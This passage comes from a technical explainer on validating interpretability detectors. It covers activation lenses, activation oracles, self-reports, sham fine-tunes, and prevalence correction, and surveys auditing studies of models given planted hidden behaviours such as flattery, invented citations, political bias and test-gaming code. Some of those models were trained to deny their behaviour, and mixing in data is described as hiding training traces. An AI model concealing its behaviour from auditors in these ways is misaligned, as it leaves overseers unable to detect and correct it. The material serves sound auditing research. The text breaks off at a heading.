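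They also measured how well the models had learned the planted fact, by averaging three tests of whether a model preferred the false version to the true one. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the fact clearly less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace shrank with a much smaller drop in learning. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to learn. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers of synthetic and web documents to plant facts in a much larger model, so the lens might have found little there, even though the facts mostly withstood challenge.

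Mixing unrelated chats into the training data doesn't always hide the training. In models trained on harmful advice, it shrank the traces that training left, but agents could still use them, and most of the misaligned behaviour remained.

A strong trace doesn't show that the model has learned the concept either. The shift is an average over unrelated texts, so it is the same for every input. By itself, it can't distinguish the four-year merger from the $2 million cancellation penalty. It reflects what the training documents have in common, which in our team's dataset may be little more than talk about arguments and mistakes.

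The team can test this by fine-tuning a control model on documents with the same vocabulary but scrambled definitions, where "sunk cost argument" refers to the merger in one place and the penalty in another. If the lens produces the same words for the control and the original fine-tuned model, those words reflect the topic of the training and are not evidence that the model learned the concept.

Broad training left much weaker traces. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training. There was one apparent exception, but only because the grading model counted seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", as relevant to chat. Chat training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, so this is a more realistic case of learning without a readable trace. Models fine-tuned to interpret food, medical or satellite images had faint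 traces, from which agents could sometimes identify the training. A dataset about fifty fallacies is broader than one about cake, so its trace may also be faint.

### Activation oracles

The lens compresses a whole fine-tuning run into a few average vectors. An activation oracle instead answers questions about the activations on a particular text. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation vector v to each placeholder's own vector h:

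h′ = h + ‖h‖ (v / ‖v‖)

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or differences between two models' activations, without separate tuning for each.

The researchers trained the oracle on three kinds of task:

- It answers questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the prompt asks for, from the activations of the conversation.
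- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.

Training the oracle took about a million examples and, for a model with 8 billion parameters, 10 hours on a single high-end GPU. All the training activations came from the starting model, so our team could train one oracle and use it on the starting model, the control fine-tune and the fine-tuned model.

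The most relevant experiment tested whether an oracle could read facts that exist only in a fine-tuned model's weights. The researchers invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes, and trained models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews about each person. They gave each model a prompt containing only "My name is" and a name, passed the activations to the oracle, and asked it for one of that person's attributes. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained oracle scored about 5% on the open models.

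Those open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same people correctly. The oracle therefore missed most of the facts the models could recall, and its failure to name a concept would be weak evidence that a model lacks it. The models' knowledge was also fragile, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. The facts may not have been easy to read from the activations on a name alone.

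Oracles did better relative to earlier methods on models that concealed information. On 20 models that each concealed a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an oracle the differences between two models' activations and passed its answers to an investigator agent. On six models trained partly on harmful advice, the agent scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as with the Activation Difference Lens. The oracle did not require the roughly 100 trial runs used to set the lens's steering strength.

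### When the oracle knows the answer itself

An oracle is a language model with its own knowledge of fallacies. It may reconstruct the merger sentence from the activations and recognise the sunk cost argument itself. Researchers call this text inversion. The oracle's answer would then be correct even if the model under test had never learned the concept. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem because a name alone doesn't reveal anyone's favourite food. The same design suits an invented concept. For example, the prompt could be "I saw a blenk this morning" and the question could be what sound the animal makes.

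For a familiar concept, the team can ask the oracle the same question about the same text using the control's activations. Suppose the oracle's answers name the sunk cost fallacy for 70% of the positives with the fine-tuned model's activations and 64% with the control's. Only the 6 extra percentage points could reflect training on the target concepts.

Oracles also give confident answers when they have little to go on. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced false and vague answers with a new training recipe, but they report that their oracles still make things up frequently. They offer some practical remedies:

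- Use AUC for yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUC was 0.83, so the probability it gave to "Yes" did contain information.
- Give the oracle activations from many tokens. When the question was why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with the last token alone to 2.10 with the last 50.
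- Ask the same question several times. On a secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. This left an answer for just 19.4% of the items.

Checking for agreement between attempts won't catch an error that the oracle makes every time. If text inversion causes it to output "sunk cost" for the control too, it may well do so in all ten attempts. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles further on narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A probe is therefore the better first choice for a yes-or-no question about a concept the team can name, while an oracle is more useful for open questions about what has changed.

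A related method works from the weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, using many synthetic fine-tunes with known labels. Adding this adapter to a compatible fine-tuned model lets the model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They describe their two demonstrations, reporting hidden behaviours and summarising new knowledge, as proofs of concept.

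### Asking the model directly

The team can ask the fine-tuned model what it learned, which requires no extra training. Two papers give some reason to expect useful answers. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when the behaviour changed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises work in which models described policies they had learned only from examples. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could state that it writes insecure code.

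In some cases, models could still do this when the fine-tuning had trained only a bias vector, a constant that the model adds to its activations on every text. The Activation Difference Lens also measures a constant shift. A correct self-report may therefore reflect only the topic of the training. The team needs to ask the control the same question, because any capable model guessing which fallacies it was taught might well mention sunk costs.

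### Detecting injected concepts

Researchers can test self-reports more strictly by adding a concept to a model's activations, so that they know the right answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and nine concepts, including cats, death and programming. They added a concept's vector to the middle layers while the model processed a short opening exchange with a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The words of the exchange were the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only from the keys and values stored in its cache.

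With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Predictions decoded from the later layers showed a much stronger signal, which faded in the last two or three layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

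The researchers checked whether the injection just made the model say "yes" more often. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers, by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, and by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the model's answer to the question about injected thoughts. These controls rule out a general bias toward "yes", but injection seems to affect uncertain answers more.

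Results also depended heavily on the prompt. A vague question about whether any concept seemed salient gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies with and without an injection) of 68% to 84%. The explanation that helped this model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

One of the prompts falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept, and asked whether the model detected this. Balanced accuracy reached 84%. The model was responding to the injection, not to any change in its weights, but its answers repeated the prompt's false explanation. If our team's model reports that fine-tuning taught it about sunk costs, it may likewise be repeating an assumption in the question.

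These experiments apply only partly to fine-tuning. An injection is strong and temporary, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights permanently and may affect activations only on relevant texts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept other researchers' criticism that naming an injected concept may show only that the concept's effects persist, not that the model recognises those effects.

### A blinded matching test

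An open-ended description is hard to score fairly. The grading model in the lens study had the right answer, so it could give credit for a vague description that would also fit many other datasets. A list of target concepts allows a stricter test.

Suppose the team taught a random fifty of a hundred concepts. An agent with the lens or an oracle then describes the fine-tuned model without seeing the list. A judge who doesn't know which concepts the team taught reads the description and picks the ten closest matches from the full list, in shuffled order. If the description contains no information about which concepts the team taught, about five of the ten will be ones it taught. The probability of eight or more by chance is 4.6%, and of nine or more, 0.8%. A description such as "trained on examples of bad reasoning" fits all hundred concepts equally well, so it would do no better than chance.

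The random choice matters because agents and judges both favour well-known fallacies. If the team has already taught the fifty best-known ones, it can add untaught concepts that are about as familiar, and also have the judge match a description of the control.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a similar test for self-reports. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled it five times, and read the probability of each number. They calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, which is 0 bits for guessing and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits in a late layer. The model identified programming 99.9% of the time but never cats or bread. Mutual information is a safer measure than the hit rate for one concept, because a model that always chose "programming" would have a 100% hit rate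 for programming but score 0 bits.

The judge may be able to match a description to a concept's name from the topic alone. To test for the concept itself, the team can have the judge choose between the dataset's definition and altered ones. For sunk costs, the alternatives might be "any mention of past spending" and "a cost that is still to come". For the cake model, they might be oven temperatures of 350°F and 500°F. If the judge finds the right topic but can't pick the right definition, the description is evidence of a trace but little evidence of whether the model acquired the concept. The team also can't tell whether the model acquired concepts that the description leaves out, since these methods tend to report the few most prominent changes.

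## Checking a detector on models whose training is known

A probe, a crosscoder and an activation oracle may disagree about whether a model has acquired the concept of sunk costs, and further study of that model may not show which is right. A team can estimate how often each method is wrong by testing it on other models whose training the team controls. This works for any detector, meaning any procedure that gives a score or a yes-or-no answer for each target concept.

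### A validation study, step by step

The study needs some models trained with each concept and some trained without it. Suppose the team trains twenty models, each on a random part of the fifty-concept dataset. The detector then has to score 1,000 pairs of a model and a concept.

Leaving out a concept's documents makes the comparison too easy, because a detector can succeed by picking up the topic. A sham fine-tune instead trains the model on documents that share the topic, style and vocabulary of the real ones but can't teach the concept. It is similar to the sham surgery used in some trials, where patients get the anaesthetic and the incision but not the treatment.

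For sunk costs, the sham documents could be the articles with scrambled definitions that also serve as a control for the Activation Difference Lens. These keep nearly all the wording of the real documents, but they may confuse a model that already knew the concept, which would make sham training easier to tell from real training. Articles on who studied sunk costs and when, with no examples, avoid this problem but match the real documents less closely. A team that has the resources should use both kinds.

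The study could then run like this:

1. For each model, randomly assign every concept to real documents, sham documents or no documents.
2. Train all the models from the same starting model, using the recipe of the fine-tune that the team wants to assess.
3. Have someone who takes no further part keep the list of assignments, give the models random names, and delete anything that reveals the training data, such as a settings file that names the dataset.
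4. Choose the detector's layer, threshold and prompts using twelve of the models and twenty-five of the concepts.
5. Freeze all of these choices, score the other eight models on the other twenty-five concepts, and hand in all 200 scores before seeing the assignments.

The split in the last two steps separates concepts as well as models. If the team tuned a threshold on sunk costs in one model and tested it on sunk costs in another, both models would have trained on the same articles, and the detector might rely on a peculiarity of those articles. The 200 scores contain less information than 200 separate experiments would, because one odd training run can shift all 25 scores for a model. For some purposes, the sample size is therefore eight models.

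Blinding matters most when a person or language model interprets the evidence, such as a list of decoded words, or grades the investigator's answers.

### The training record is not an answer key

The list of assignments records what each model trained on, but the team wants to detect what each model acquired. Suppose 70 of the 200 test combinations received real documents, and the model acquired the concept in only 50 of them. One detector flags exactly those 50. Another responds to some sign of the real documents and flags all 70. If the team grades both against the list, the second looks perfect and the first seems to have missed 20 combinations, but the first made no mistakes and the second raised 20 false alarms.

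The list can also omit a concept the model has learned, because documents about other fallacies may improve a model's grasp of the sunk cost fallacy even if it never saw the sunk cost documents.

The reference label therefore has to come from behavioural tests. For each combination, the team can measure the model's gain over the models that received no documents on that concept, using near-misses and tasks that never name the concept. The team should choose the cut-off for "acquired" before running any detector. Many gains will fall near the cut-off, and these should be reported separately rather than dropped. Partial learning is common in use, so dropping them would make every detector look better than it will be.

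The detector must not reuse the reference tests. If both use the same questions, they will agree whether or not either is right. New questions in the same format reduce this problem but don't remove it. For example, a model that understands sunk costs but does badly on multiple-choice questions will fail both sets, and the detector will look accurate when both results are wrong. The two tests should differ in format, in scenarios, and preferably in the language model that wrote or graded them. The reference test could be giving advice on half-built warehouses, graded by arithmetic, while the detector's test could be labeling arguments from advice columns.

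A probe is more independent of a behavioural test, but the comparison is harder to interpret. When the probe detects a concept that doesn't appear in the behavioural tests, either the probe has given a false positive or the tests have missed the concept. A second behavioural test in another format can sometimes show which. Otherwise the study measures how well the probe predicts one kind of behaviour, and the team should describe the probe's accuracy in those terms.

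### AuditBench

Much of the published evidence on models whose training is known comes from auditing, in which investigators try to discover a behaviour unknown to them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

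The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others with SDF on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method trained on answers rewritten to remove the confession. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with both ways of planting them and both ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

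Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether each model showed its behaviour rather than relying on the training record. They wrote scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour and had a language model grade 50 responses from each model. Every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

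| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many inputs written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
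| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to activations. Text completion did particularly well on the SDF models, with a success rate of 86.6% after the milder training against confessions and 82.6% after KTO. These models were trained on plain documents about the behaviour, so they may produce something similar when they continue raw text. That would reveal what the model was trained on, which a team checking whether training worked already knows.

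Tools that read or change activations helped only on SDF models with the milder training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained with both demonstrations and KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

One case shows why development and test models should be separate. On an SDF model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The twelve models the researchers set aside for developing their tools include one with this behaviour and training method. The reported totals appear to include those twelve models, so the totals may be somewhat too favourable. All twelve had the milder training, which could also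 partly explain why the activation tools worked better on models trained that way.

A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to write programs that pass only the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators pursued these false leads. A validation study should therefore score the investigators' final answers as well as the detector's raw output.

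Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a clean model. Our team needs that rate too. Allowing the investigator ten guesses also makes success easier, especially for common faults such as flattery. A detector for fifty concepts has to give an answer for each one, and many of the concepts will be absent.

### The Model Organism Lottery

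AuditBench's models all show their trained behaviours, but to different degrees, which makes comparisons between training methods hard to interpret. Suppose a probe detects the concept of sunk costs in 90% of models trained on documents and 50% of models trained on demonstrations. If the first group scores 0.85 on the behavioural tests and the second scores 0.60, the probe's detection rate may be higher for the first group only because those models learned more.

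Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, starting from either OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Each model has one of three quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

The researchers used seven training methods. Six add a quirk to a finished model, using chat examples, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each was used with and without unrelated data mixed in at a ratio of 1:1. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated a stage of OLMo's original training, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, and introduced the quirk by rewriting or adding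 pairs. Fewer than 2.5% of all the pairs carried the quirk.

Each model's expression rate was the share of its replies to 435 relevant prompts that showed the quirk. Adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data made the rates for each quirk similar across models, with nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The amount of training this took varied widely. For the cake facts in OLMo, training on documents alone took 960 examples, while DPO with mixed data took 13,504.

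The training record lists both the submarine quirk and the Italian food quirk as planted, but the models showed them at very different rates. The OLMo models with the submarine quirk showed it in 75% to 81% of replies, compared with 21% for the original model. Those with the Italian food quirk showed it in only 9% to 15%, compared with 3%. A study that counted every model as positive would mark a detector wrong for missing a preference that appears in about one relevant reply in eight.

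The researchers then tried four ways of reading the models, mostly on activation differences between each model and its original version:

- An activation oracle described the differences on unrelated prompts, and an investigator who didn't know the quirk guessed it from the descriptions.
- Steering added the average difference while the model wrote, and another such investigator compared the steered and unsteered text.
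- The logit lens converted the differences into words using the model's own output layer, and a judge who knew the quirk marked the relevant words.
- The Jacobian lens did the same after correcting for what later layers would do to the activations.

They also checked that an investigator couldn't guess the quirk from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts alone. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed this check, so the main results leave out the submarine models trained on documents.

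### How far detection varied

The logit lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo illustrate how much the results vary. The last two columns show how much probability the lens assigned to words related to the quirk.

| Training method | Expression rate | Final layer | Layer before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
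| Chat examples, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Chat examples, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

At the final layer, the quirk is 20 times as visible in the last model as in the first, although the first mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the last model has the lowest score. A detector fixed at one layer would therefore rank the training methods quite differently from one fixed at the next. The paper's main results use the best layer for each model. An investigator who doesn't know the quirk can't choose that layer, so the results overstate what these tools would achieve in a blinded study.

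Few patterns held across quirks, tools and starting models. The most consistent was that models trained with integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in essentially every case. When only the source of the training data differed, submarine models trained on synthetic examples were harder to read than those trained on adapted real conversations, even though both expressed the quirk at similar rates. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences in scores. But the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which the tools mostly couldn't read, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

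The results for mixed data seem to contradict the study that introduced the Activation Difference Lens, where adding even a little web text shrank the trace. With oracles on OLMo, mixing lowered the score substantially in two comparisons, raised it substantially in two and changed it little in four. The earlier study kept the number of documents about a fact fixed while adding web text, so a weaker trace sometimes came with weaker learning. Szablewski and colleagues instead trained each model until it expressed the quirk often enough, which may explain the difference. For the cake facts with DPO, the mixed version saw about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed version 2,688. The extra exposure may have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

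The 96 additional models were students. The researchers took a clean model and trained it on chat replies written by a model that already had the quirk. Teacher and student always came from different starting models, to rule out the kind of hidden transfer that passed on the preference for owls. The students reached expression rates similar to their teachers', but oracles identified the quirk far less often:

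| Models | Average oracle success |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on chat examples | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the tools partly detect the unnatural style of the training data. A student learns the quirk from replies in its teacher's ordinary style, so there is less for the tools to find. If so, a detector validated on models trained on synthetic documents could miss most of the same behaviour in a model that learned it from natural text.

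The paper estimates false alarms by having the judge for one quirk grade the results for another. For oracles, the upper estimate was 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other. Nearly all of the 6.4% came from a single prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines. This is a sensible check on the judge, but a model trained on cake recipes is an easy negative when testing for submarines. A harder negative would be a sham fine-tune on military history that mentions submarines no more often than usual.

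For our team, matching means comparing training methods only among models with similar scores on the behavioural tests. The study should also include several levels of acquisition, for instance by saving each model when it reaches 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a concept. A useful detector's score should rise with the level. The Lottery can't show whether the four tools' scores do this, because it kept each quirk at a single rate. Its models are also tiny by current standards, and all three quirks are things the model tends to say, which are quite different from a rule for sorting arguments.

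### Damaged models

Two models can have the same expression rate and differ greatly in everything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show two models with the cake facts that express them equally often. On ordinary questions, one answers normally and the other repeats itself. They propose checking three things before using a model to test a detector:

- **The behaviour.** The model shows it when it should, and doesn't when the researchers remove the feature that triggers it.
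- **General ability.** The model stays close to the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a test of chat quality.
- **Naturalness.** A judge can't tell the model's written reasoning on maths problems from the original's, and activation differences on unrelated text don't give the training topic away.

They applied these checks to 19 models from the Lottery and repeated some of its tests. The logit lens tended to reveal a model's quirk more clearly when the model scored higher on MMLU (correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and naturalness of reasoning (0.58).

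This is surprising because narrow training has been found to make detection too easy, but both can be true of the same models. Uniform training data leaves a trace that tools can find. In the cake models trained on documents, 22% to 25% of the words decoded from activation differences concerned the quirk. But heavy training can disrupt how a model turns its activations into words, which the logit lens depends on. Questioning a model also requires that it can still answer. Wang and colleagues examined Pando, a set of released models that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models were trained using only the words "yes" and "no", and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

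The 0.76 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 19 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the models aren't independent, because they share three quirks and a few training methods. The training method could also affect both measurements. DPO generally preserved more ability than training on example answers, and it may separately make a quirk easier to read. Wang and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

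They also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. Each test had a matching set of questions without the triggering feature. Among the models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage to a model can therefore bias a validation study in either direction, so a team can't correct for it by assuming one direction.

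Their advice is to prefer DPO to training on example answers, to avoid mixing in general chat data, and to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

For one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while q = 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Reducing q also restored most of the medical accuracy lost in training. The advice on chat data conflicts with the earlier recommendation to mix in unrelated text to hide the trace. Here, mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up habits from it, such as writing in bullet points. Mixing also couldn't hide the trace any better, because these models had almost no readable trace to begin with.

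The same formula can be used to make models with different levels of a concept with little effort. A team could take one model trained on sunk costs, create versions with q from 0.2 to 1, run the behavioural tests on each, and check whether the detector's scores correlate with the test results.

Which validation models are realistic depends on who is using the detector. An outside auditor doesn't know how a suspicious model learned its behaviour, so the auditor needs a detector that works across many training methods. Our team knows how it trained its own model, so it should train its validation models the same way. If it used 40,000 uniform documents, the validation models should too, even though the resulting models are unnatural. The team should then check that the validation models, the shams and the actual model have lost similar amounts of general ability. If the actual model is much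 more damaged than the others, the study's error rates may not apply to it.

### From planted quirks to natural behaviour

Researchers planted the behaviours in all these models. Testing a detector on natural behaviour is harder because nobody knows the right explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid this problem by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, as a good explanation should. Researchers can check the prediction by running the model.

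Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model searches the responses for anything unexpected. An investigator agent then makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measures how each affects the behaviour. In one case, the prompt led Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

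Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain change to the prompt will alter the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the rate of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those changes were worth testing. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It does this with and without a tool that reads the model's activations, and the tool's value is how much it improves the estimates.

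Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement from activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of an activation. The result held for two models under test and for predictors from three companies, even after extensive tuning of the prompts and settings. The predictor used the tools, but cases where they misled it or left out important information offset the cases where they helped. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For only 0.6% of the true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other.

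The paper suggests a reason for the contrast with auditing. A planted quirk often shows up as something that doesn't belong, such as the concept of submarines in the activations for a question about the weather, so a tool only has to report the odd item. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, such as the name of an input, so the tool has to show which of many ordinary features caused the behaviour.

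This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the behaviour, from planted to natural, and the task, from finding what is wrong with the model to predicting whether a particular edit matters. A tool might be good at suggesting ideas and poor at choosing between them, whatever the behaviour's origin. Asking a predictor to judge the same kind of claims about AuditBench's models would separate the effects of the two changes. The test also excludes tools that change activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment, and nobody knows how many of the claims can be predicted without running it. The results therefore make success on planted quirks poor evidence that the tools will work on natural behaviour, but they don't prove that the tools are useless there.

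Concepts probably resemble the natural cases more. A model that has the concept of sunk costs must be able to identify which costs the company can no longer avoid in a prompt full of costs, but the concept needn't be active when the prompt is about the weather. A detector that works by finding out-of-place topics could do very well on submarines and cake and still be unable to tell whether the model makes this distinction.

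The team can adapt the prediction test to find out. It writes claims about the warehouse problems, such as "if the company had already spent $50 million instead of $5 million, the model's advice would change" or "if finishing cost $6 million instead of $3 million, the advice would change". It runs the fine-tuned model and the shams on the original and changed problems to see which claims are true of each model. A predictor then judges the claims from one conversation, first without the detector's output and then with it. For a model that has acquired the concept, the first claim should be false and the second true, while a sham may respond to both changes. If the detector's output doesn't help the predictor tell these models apart, the detector isn't measuring what the team wants to know, even if it named every planted quirk correctly.

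## From scores to an estimate for the whole set of concepts

Suppose the team has validated a detector and runs it on the real fine-tuned model, and it flags 20 of the 50 concepts. The number the model actually acquired is probably different, because the detector misses some concepts and wrongly flags others. If the team knows how often each error happens, it can correct the count.

### Correcting the count

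Sensitivity is the share of acquired concepts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of concepts the model did not acquire that the detector leaves unflagged. The validation study estimates both. The flagged concepts are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

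flagged share + specificity − 1 = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. Here is the correction for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, first with 20 flags and then with 10:

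| | 20 of 50 flagged | 10 of 50 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true share | (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.429 | (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.143 |
| Concepts acquired | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Correct flags | 17.1 | 5.7 |
| False flags | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Acquired concepts without a flag | 4.3 | 1.4 |

With 20 flags, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the raw count is close to the estimate, but with 10 flags they don't, and the raw count is 40% too high.

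The difference matters even more for a claim about one concept. If the detector flags sunk costs, the chance that the model acquired the concept is 17.1 / 20 = 86% in the first case and 5.7 / 10 = 57% in the second. The detector and its output for sunk costs are the same in both cases, but the model acquired fewer of the other concepts in the second. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on that number, so it can't be copied from the validation study. If the models in that study had acquired a quarter of the concepts, the value would have been 73%, which is wrong for both cases. These percentages are also averages over the flagged concepts, and a concept that scored far above the threshold is more likely to have been acquired than one that barely passed.

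### Uncertainty in the error rates

Suppose the detector raised no false alarms about sunk costs in 20 control models. Its false alarm rate could still be as high as 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper bound, because at that rate it would raise none in 20 models 5% of the time (0.861²⁰ = 0.05). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and 10 flags, the estimated number of acquired concepts is 12.5 if the false alarm rate is zero and 4.6 if it is 13.9%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 control models with no false alarms.

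For example, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. When few people have the disease, or a model has acquired few concepts, most of the validation effort should go into estimating specificity.

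The standard variance formula fails when there are no false alarms. The estimated specificity is then 1, so the term specificity × (1 − specificity) is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty about specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. Twenty clean models with no false alarms then give a specificity of 21/22, or 0.955.

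If the validation study had 50 acquired and 150 unacquired cases, and all the detector's errors were independent, the standard error for the fifty concepts would be about 4 concepts with either 20 or 10 flags. The rough 95% ranges would be 14 to 29 concepts for 20 flags and 0 to 14 for 10. These ranges rely on a normal approximation. Rogan and Gladen's own interval uses the same approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it is known to perform poorly. Simulating the whole procedure is safer, and it also lets the team drop the assumption of independence, which is a more serious problem than the normal approximation.

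### Why more prompts don't replace more training runs

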